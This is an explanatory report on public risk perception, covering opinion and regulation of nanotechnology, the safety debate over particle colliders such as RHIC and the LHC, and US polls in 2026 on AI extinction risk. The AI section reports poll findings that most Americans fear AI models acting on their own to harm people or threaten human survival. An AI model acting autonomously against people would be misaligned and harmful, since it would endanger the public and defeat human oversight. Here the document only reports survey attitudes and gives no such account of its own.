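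The scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits, particularly for medicine and the environment. The public worried more about five of the seven possible drawbacks: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. But more of the scientists expected new health problems (about 30 percent, compared with 20 percent of the public) and more pollution (20 percent, compared with 15 percent). Both groups worried least about the robots. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers saw them as a risk, so grey goo had made little lasting impression.

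In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, the lead author, Dietram Scheufele, explains that scientists were saying "we don't know" because nobody had done the research. This reversed expert-public gap therefore shouldn't be read as secret alarm among scientists. Most people had no way of knowing that the research was missing. In November 2006, for example, an environmental group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles as pesticides, since silver kills bacteria. Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of these products. Scheufele and colleagues say the public largely failed to notice.

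The reversal is also limited to two items in one country. A small Swiss study found the usual pattern, with lay people more worried than experts, and a later Australian survey found the public more worried than people who worked with nanotechnology in universities, business and government. Experts seem to have worried more than the public where they knew of a specific gap in the evidence, and less about nearly everything else.

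### Balanced information and divided readers

Several polls found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more. Some researchers inferred that the public would warm to it as information spread, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) tested this hypothesis against a rival, cultural cognition, which holds that people's judgements of risk follow their values. Someone who admires free enterprise, for example, will be reluctant to believe that an industry is dangerous, because that belief would justify restricting it.

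The researchers ran the experiment online in December 2006 with about 1,850 Americans. Everyone read two sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. About 350 people, chosen at random, also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments, and one on its possible risks, such as invisible monitoring devices and harm from breathing in particles. All participants then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or great. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

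A questionnaire measured each person's values on two scales. The first, from individualist to communitarian, roughly measured whether the person favored leaving people to look after themselves or putting the group's needs first. The second, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measured how comfortable the person was with differences in rank and wealth.

| Group | Average score without information | Average score with information |
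|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical people | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Reading the same two paragraphs of information had almost no effect on the overall average, but it pushed people with different values in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists (by 0.08 points) among people who hadn't read the information, but less favourable by 0.24 points among those who had.

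The experiment also suggests why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. Among participants given no information, 81 percent of those already familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. More likely, some people's outlook makes them both interested in new technology and relaxed about risk. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), also found no support for the hypothesis that familiarity with nanotechnology makes people view it more favorably.

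These averages are good evidence of the effect's direction, but "polarization" is a strong word for its size. The two extreme groups moved 0.32 points relative to each other on a scale spanning three points. The informed group was fairly small once divided by values, and the researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant.

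Kahan and Rejeski (2009) summarise two follow-up experiments in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever that expert argued. When they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, their views converged. In the other, the researchers emphasised uses of nanotechnology against frightening problems, such as arsenic in groundwater. This made people think nanotechnology itself was more dangerous, apparently because their anxiety about the problems extended to the technology.

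Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food. It did not, but this does not refute the experiments, because they showed how people react when asked to read about nanotechnology, and few people outside the laboratory read about it. No political party or large movement took a side either, so people had no cue about what people like them were supposed to think.

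### Why the backlash did not come

Low awareness is the most obvious explanation, and it must be partly right, since people cannot campaign against something they have never heard of. But low awareness itself needs explaining. Few Europeans had thought much about GM soya before 1996 either, and they learned about it because of the controversy. It is harder to explain why nobody managed to start a controversy over nanotechnology, which had a campaign group, a prince and plenty of alarming headlines against it.

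Visible benefits probably helped nanotechnology avoid widespread fear. Gaskell and colleagues found that many Europeans rejected GM food because they saw no use for it, whereas early nanotechnology products included clearer sunscreens, stain-resistant clothes and better tennis balls. Food is again a partial exception. In a 2007 Swiss study, Michael Siegrist and colleagues found that people saw more benefit in using nanotechnology in food packaging than in the food itself. But benefits can't fully explain the lack of fear, because many buyers did not know that the products involved nanotechnology.

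Nanotechnology also had no event that alarmed the public as Three Mile Island and BSE had, although there were candidates. In March 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. The ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium. Germany's risk assessment institute then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the story faded. Two years later, researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw the same kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. This was close to what the academies had feared, but it caused hardly any public alarm.

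The absence of a signal event itself needs some explanation. An accident becomes a signal when people already distrust the authorities and someone keeps drawing attention to it. The British had learned from the BSE scandal to distrust assurances about food, but nanotechnology had no comparable history. Scheufele and colleagues found that university and industry scientists were among the sources Americans trusted most on nanotechnology, well ahead of regulators and the news media.

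Governments and scientists had also tried to involve the public early, hoping to avoid the mistakes they had made with GM food. The academies held workshops with members of the public, and in 2005 a British "citizens' jury" spent several weeks questioning experts. These exercises may have made officials more careful, but they don't explain well why whole countries stayed calm, because they involved so few people. Some who favoured engagement also really wanted to persuade the public. Currall and colleagues wanted to "educate the public aggressively", and critics replied in the same journal that this assumed the technology should go ahead.

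The vagueness of the word "nanotechnology" may have mattered more. According to the two academies, the various nanotechnologies have only their tiny size in common. The term covers computer chips, paints, wound dressings and sunscreens, so a worry about one of them does not easily spread to the others. Many people object to genetic modification of food in itself, whereas "nano" described only a size, and Apple used it to sell a music player in 2005. Companies could also drop the word when it became inconvenient, as the retailers of silver food containers did.

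Nobody can measure how much each of these factors contributed, because nanotechnology happened only once. The vague label and the lack of a distrusted authority seem to explain more than public engagement does. Luck may also have played a part, since the public might have reacted quite differently if the German spray had contained nanoparticles.

### Rules without a scare

The first American law on nanotechnology, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, was mainly meant to promote it. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. It also required the government to consider ethical, environmental and social concerns, including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", with input from citizens' panels. But it set no safety rules for products, which remained subject to existing laws on chemicals, food and drugs.

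The academies' 2004 report was more specific about safety. The academies rejected a general moratorium, but recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that governments ban releasing them to clean up polluted groundwater until more was known. They also recommended that regulators treat nanoparticle versions of existing chemicals as new substances and that companies publish their safety data. They proposed a British research centre on the risks, at a cost of £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

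The British government welcomed the report but did not fund the centre. In 2007 its advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, found that the government had spent only about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Britain and the United States also asked companies to volunteer information about the nanomaterials they made. The British scheme attracted only about a dozen submissions in two years. The EPA estimated in 2009 that the American scheme had missed about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market, and it did not make reporting compulsory until 2017.

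The EU went further. Since July 2013, cosmetics sold there have had to show the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial in the ingredients list, and companies must notify the Commission before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, had no specific requirements for nanomaterials until January 2020, more than 15 years after the academies had recommended similar rules. Companies registering a chemical now have to describe its nanoscale forms and provide safety data on them.

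The EU's best-known restriction concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment that manufacturers had put in sweets, icing and chewing gum for decades. Up to half of the particles in the food grade are nanoscale. France suspended its use in food from 2020. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer call the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and an EU-wide ban took full effect in August 2022. Health Canada reviewed the evidence that year and found no conclusive proof that the additive endangers consumers. The ban may therefore be stricter than necessary, but little is lost if it is, because the pigment only makes food look whiter.

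Public calm arguably gave regulators time to learn. In 2004 they had no agreed definition of a nanomaterial and few reliable tests, so a strict law written at the height of the grey goo story might have regulated the wrong things. A moratorium would have delayed many harmless products. No public health disaster has followed from the slower approach, but that is only limited reassurance about nanotubes, because any harm could take decades to appear, as it did with asbestos.

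But learning requires data, and for years governments collected little. The scientists had worried about this lack of research in 2007, but so few voters asked about it that ministers could delay it without political consequences. Since 2013, France has made companies declare each year the nanomaterials they produce, import or distribute. Other governments could have done the same much earlier, without a ban or a frightened public.

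## What happened when people feared a particle collider could destroy the Earth?

Unlike the machines in the grey goo scenario, which nobody knew how to build, particle colliders were real and had published start dates. A few critics said that switching one on could end the world. Physicists answered them in great detail, the courts declined to intervene, and most people soon lost interest.

A collider accelerates beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The two that caused alarm were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RHIC started up in 2000 and the LHC in September 2008.

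### From a reader's letter to a lawsuit

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. If it survived and fell into the Earth, it might gradually swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the same issue that RHIC could not credibly make one. But in *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts that Wilczek then raised another possibility, strangelets, which are hypothetical specks of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary atoms. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across.

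Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that month *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and in August *New Scientist* followed with "Black Hole Ate My Planet". Critics also raised the possibility of vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a more stable one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Two groups of physicists published reassuring reports that autumn, and Johnson says media interest then died down.

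The fear returned on a larger scale with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In March 2008, Wagner and a co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii to stop it. CERN released a new safety report in June, according to Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008), but the coverage continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could the Large Hadron Collider destroy Earth?* complained of a "slew of articles" quoting doomsayers and firmly answered no. The German chemist Otto Rössler predicted that the world would end within four years of the switch-on, according to *Physicists Collide with Doomsayers* (2008). In the last days before the switch-on, Discover's *Letter to LHC Scientists* relayed a report in *The Telegraph* that physicists were receiving death threats and that people were telephoning CERN in tears.

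It is hard to say how many people were really afraid, because most of the evidence is press coverage and lawsuits. In one proper poll, the firm UMR questioned 750 adults in New Zealand in September 2008. Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008) reports that 27 percent were moderately to very concerned that the collider would create a black hole and end the world, including 8 percent who were very concerned. But Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* seems to apply the 27 percent only to the 53 percent who had followed the news, which would make it about 14 percent of everyone. Either way, a noticeable minority was worried, though the poll covered only one small country at the height of the publicity. Morgan's *A Nation of Doomsayers* reports that 25 to 30 percent of votes in an online *Guardian* poll went to the black hole, but this is very weak evidence, since readers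 chose whether to take part and many were probably joking.

### What nature has already tried

The main safety argument is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles that natural processes in space accelerate to enormous energies, and they constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars. If such collisions could destroy a planet, there should be signs of it.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the number of collisions planned for the LHC with the number cosmic rays have already caused. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on, each with an energy of 7 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so it needs far more energy, about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, to produce an equally violent collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth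 every second, which amounts to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the whole surface in 4.5 billion years. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the LHC's planned total on Earth about 100,000 times over. The Sun's surface area is 10,000 times larger, which raises the figure to about a billion.

The same reasoning seems to rule out the danger of vacuum decay. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC's planned ten-year run would add only 2 × 10¹¹.

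The comparison with cosmic rays, however, has a gap for black holes and strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, the debris flies off at great speed, and a new black hole might pass through the Earth into space. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays therefore doesn't show that a slow black hole would be harmless.

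Most black holes made in cosmic-ray collisions would start out electrically charged, and a charged object loses speed as it passes through matter, so the Earth and the Sun would have collected them in large numbers by now. This argument doesn't cover stable black holes that are neutral, so in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) looked at much denser bodies. A white dwarf has roughly the mass of the Sun in the volume of the Earth, and would stop even a fast, neutral black hole.

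Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC cannot make black holes at all. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star, and found that:

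- if the distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do the Earth any harm;
- if it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see, some of them more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so at any distance where the Earth would be in danger, the white dwarfs would not have survived. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

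Black holes made by the LHC could threaten the Earth only if several unlikely things are true. Extra dimensions must exist and be within the LHC's reach. The black holes must also fail to evaporate, although Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that they should, and a tiny one should vanish almost instantly. And they must still lose their electric charge, even though that process relies on much the same physics as evaporation.

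The safety case for strangelets relies more on theory. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has survived. But fast strangelets might break up in the lunar soil before they could do any damage. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), three theorists at CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and leave slow debris. If these strangelets were dangerous, new stars would sweep them up and later explode, but astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but live long enough to do harm on Earth.

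Jaffe and colleagues admitted that sufficiently odd assumptions could defeat both arguments, so they relied instead on the conditions a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be negatively charged and stable even in tiny lumps, called strangelets, and a collider would have to be able to make it. They considered each condition unlikely. Results from RHIC later strengthened their case by showing that its collisions reached more than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming in that heat to the chance of producing an ice cube in a furnace, and expected strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC.

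### How small is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected that RHIC's defenders had called certain limits on the risk reassuring without asking how small a risk of killing everyone must be to be acceptable, though Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to get an upper limit on the expected number of deaths.

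| Limit on the strangelet risk from ten years of RHIC | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| CERN theorists, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

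No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people, which averages out to 120 deaths, is at least as bad, so showing that the risk was no higher than this could not by itself justify going ahead. Such figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero, because the absence of a disaster so far can only rule out risks above a certain size.

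Kent also found plain mistakes. The CERN theorists had said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit allowed a risk of up to 2 in a billion a year, which over that time adds up to as much as a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers had described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent complained, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

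Kent suggested applying the British standard for radioactive waste, which aims to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Scaled up to the whole population, that standard would require the yearly risk of destroying the Earth to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or below 10⁻²² if future generations are counted. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. But public safety agencies routinely make the same kind of calculation, and his objection makes sense only if the probability itself is meaningless. That may be true of a worst-case limit, but then the limit shouldn't reassure anyone either. Kent's figure of 10⁻²² is less persuasive, because hardly anyone could show that any activity meets it.

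### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report can only estimate the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the report may matter more than the figure it gives. They wrote the full probability as:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

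Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Then:

P(disaster) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

Including the possibility of error raises the risk to about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

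In 2005, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. The survival of white dwarfs is evidence that largely avoids this problem, because one could be destroyed without killing the astronomers who would notice.

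Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent to meet that limit. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle whether the LHC was safe.

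The physicists' earlier reports already contain a partial answer. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that the assumptions needed to get around the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Similarly, an error in the white dwarf calculation would not affect whether black holes evaporate. If, to use invented figures, there were a 1 in 100 chance that the LHC can make black holes, a 1 in 10,000 chance that these don't evaporate, and a 1 in 100 chance that they lose their charge anyway, the chance of disaster if that calculation were flawed would be at most 1 in 100 million, far below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues themselves praised Giddings and Mangano for having several lines of defence.

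This seems to me a good but incomplete answer, because the failures may be connected. If physicists are badly wrong about evaporation, they may also be wrong about other things the safety case depends on.

Another common objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this objection "Pascal's mugging" and considers it irrelevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, as they are for AI.

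### Laboratories that reviewed themselves

No outside authority had the job of checking any of this. Brookhaven's director chose the four physicists who reviewed RHIC. They included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of RHIC's experiments. CERN's management commissioned the LHC reviews of 2003 and 2008. Four of the five scientists behind the 2008 report worked at CERN, and the fifth was from Moscow. Outsiders on CERN's scientific policy committee then checked the report, but the committee normally advises CERN on its research.

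These reviewers knew the physics better than anyone else, but they also had a lot to lose. Johnson quotes Mangano saying that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero, a former head of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wrote that many colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Kent adds that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version of its report, which contained the withdrawn reassurances.

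The reasons for confidence also kept changing. In 1999 Wilczek argued that accelerators were too weak to make black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined this. In 2003 CERN's reviewers relied on black holes evaporating, which at least one leading theorist questioned the following year, and by 2008 CERN had added the argument from white dwarfs. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats these changes as a sign that the question was less simple than it looked, and says that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of the points raised by one critic, the physicist Rainer Plaga. A kinder reading is that the safety case improved each time someone found a weakness. But people outside the official panels often found the weaknesses, and nothing obliged the laboratories to listen to them.

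### What a court could do

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sued in several courts and lost in all of them. Swiss courts dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008 with a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American contribution to the LHC was too small to bring it under US environmental law, though she wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, saying that a speculative fear of harm was not enough. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also turned down a complaint that year because the plaintiff had not explained coherently how the disaster could happen and could not rely on a general distrust of physics instead.

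Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these hurdles, and found that the usual legal methods don't work. An American court can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendant would from a halt. The end of the world easily outweighs a delayed experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious, and few judges can follow the physics well enough to decide. Expert witnesses don't settle the matter either, because nearly all particle physicists have a stake in their field.

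Comparing costs and benefits is no easier. The American judge Richard Posner tried it for RHIC in 2004, using this sum:

net benefit = value of the research − cost of the machine − (chance of disaster × loss)

Posner assumed that the collider would produce $2.1 billion in research benefits and cost $1.7 billion, with a one in a million chance over ten years of a disaster that would cause a loss of $500 trillion. These figures gave a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed the research benefits to $3 billion and the disaster loss to $180 trillion, which seemed just as reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

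The chance of disaster matters even more. If that chance is at most one in a trillion a year, the limit Tegmark and Bostrom give, and each of six billion lives is valued at $5 million, the expected loss over ten years is at most $300,000. In another calculation, Johnson also counts the next five billion years of human life, which raises the expected loss to about $39 trillion, so a judge could use this method to justify almost any decision.

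Johnson therefore proposed that courts judge the people and the process behind a safety claim. A judge would ask how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether groupthink could have misled the scientists, and whether they had a stake in the answer. Investigators have considered such factors before, as when they blamed the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* on NASA's culture as well as a piece of foam. Johnson thought CERN did not do very well in a preliminary assessment, but he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

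The proposal would probably expose careless reviews, but bias in a safety report doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and almost any large laboratory would fail a strict test of self-interest. A court that looked only at the scientists could stop a harmless machine because its owners had handled criticism badly. It is sensible to require a coherent account of the harm first, as the German court did, although Plaga's detailed paper might have met that requirement.

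### Why no regulator followed

In November 2008, The Society Pages (2008) quoted the sociologist Robert Bartholomew as predicting that the number of believers would grow in the short term, as the first collisions approached. There is little sign that it did. A faulty electrical connection had caused a helium leak and stopped the LHC days after its switch-on, before it had collided any beams. By the time collisions began in November 2009, most of the audience had stopped paying attention. In *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, Dacey (2010) reports that John Ellis of CERN suspected many people had watched the switch-on only to see "whether or not we would be blown to smithereens".

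When people fear a disaster on a particular date, the fear fades easily once that date passes safely. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 and has since run at nearly its full design energy without any sign of black holes, and RHIC ran for 25 years. This doesn't prove that the colliders were safe, since a slowly growing black hole could go unnoticed for a long time, but few people reason that way about a machine that has worked for years.

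Fear of colliders did not produce a lasting movement, even though they ought to score very high on dread, since destroying the Earth is about as catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable as a hazard can be. Opponents of nuclear power could fight a plant near their homes, and opponents of GM food could refuse to buy it, but the collider's opponents had nothing to boycott and no local vote to win. They were a few individuals without a large organisation, and nearly all specialists disagreed with them. The helium leak did not become a signal event, perhaps because a broken magnet has nothing to do with black holes.

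Without public pressure, governments had little reason to act. Johnson imagines a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" whose rules a court could simply enforce, but nobody created one. It would have had very few machines to supervise, and it would have needed the agreement of some 20 member states, already paying for the LHC, to cover CERN. Kent had asked for acceptable risk levels agreed in advance and for reviewers with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues had asked for a "red team" to argue that the danger was real. Both proposals would have been cheap compared with a collider that cost several billion dollars. The lack of a regulator probably did no harm, because the physics arguments for safety were strong. But if someone raises a similar fear about the next large collider, its owners will again choose who reviews it.

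## How worried is the public about AI?

Only a minority feared particle colliders, and their fear faded once the machines were running. Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) has instead grown as more people have used it. Most Americans now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But how concerned they say they are depends heavily on how pollsters ask, and few voters so far have ranked AI among the issues that matter most to them.

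### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, called for slower AI development. A researcher also left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Results from five American polls appeared within about three weeks.

From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought this was "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

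CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of respondents were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

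The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Party differences were larger in the fifth poll, which YouGov ran for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

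The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls deserve more weight than YouGov's because they choose people at random, whereas YouGov draws on a panel that anyone can join and then adjusts the results to match the population. Volunteer panels can produce badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3 percent did. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared only random-sample surveys. In all five that he found in 2026, more people were negative than positive about AI, so there isn't much doubt about the general direction of American opinion.

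### How the question changes the answer

Depending on the question, between about a quarter and almost three quarters of the public express concern about extinction from AI. Two other polls help to show the range. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 American citizens in June 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026.

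| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| A significant risk, or almost certain | Public First, September 2026 | 37% |
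| Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | *The Argument*, June 2026 | 27% |

Some of the spread reflects the dates, but much of it probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could be very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake, and still say that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with because it refers to something that "could potentially" threaten survival. Roser says the 73 percent "believe there is a risk", which is fair if that includes very small risks.

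Some answers may also express general unease about technology. When YouGov asked Americans, without naming AI, whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41 percent said they were. That is close to the 43 percent who had said so about AI in June 2025.

People's numerical estimates of risk can be hard to interpret. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans how likely each of 15 global disasters was to happen within ten years and harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of them would happen in that time. One possible reason is that the middle option on the scale was 40 to 60 percent, and people who are unsure tend to choose the middle.

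In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was far below one in a million. Most people apparently have no settled probability in mind.

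Answers to policy questions also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. In the *Politico* poll, 48 percent said AI was good enough and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options instead of two. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would evidently be content with something milder.

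Judging by these polls, perhaps a quarter to two fifths of Americans see extinction from AI as a serious prospect. Roughly another third worry about it but don't think it especially likely.

### From 2017 to 2026

In the first surveys, the public mildly favoured AI but did not know much about it. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 51 percent of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31 percent opposed it, and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 41 percent supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know. Respondents rated harm from AI among the least likely and least serious of 15 global risks. But even then, before ChatGPT was released, 12 percent expected the arrival of highly capable machines to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

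Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on public opinion about AI are rare. The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
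|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

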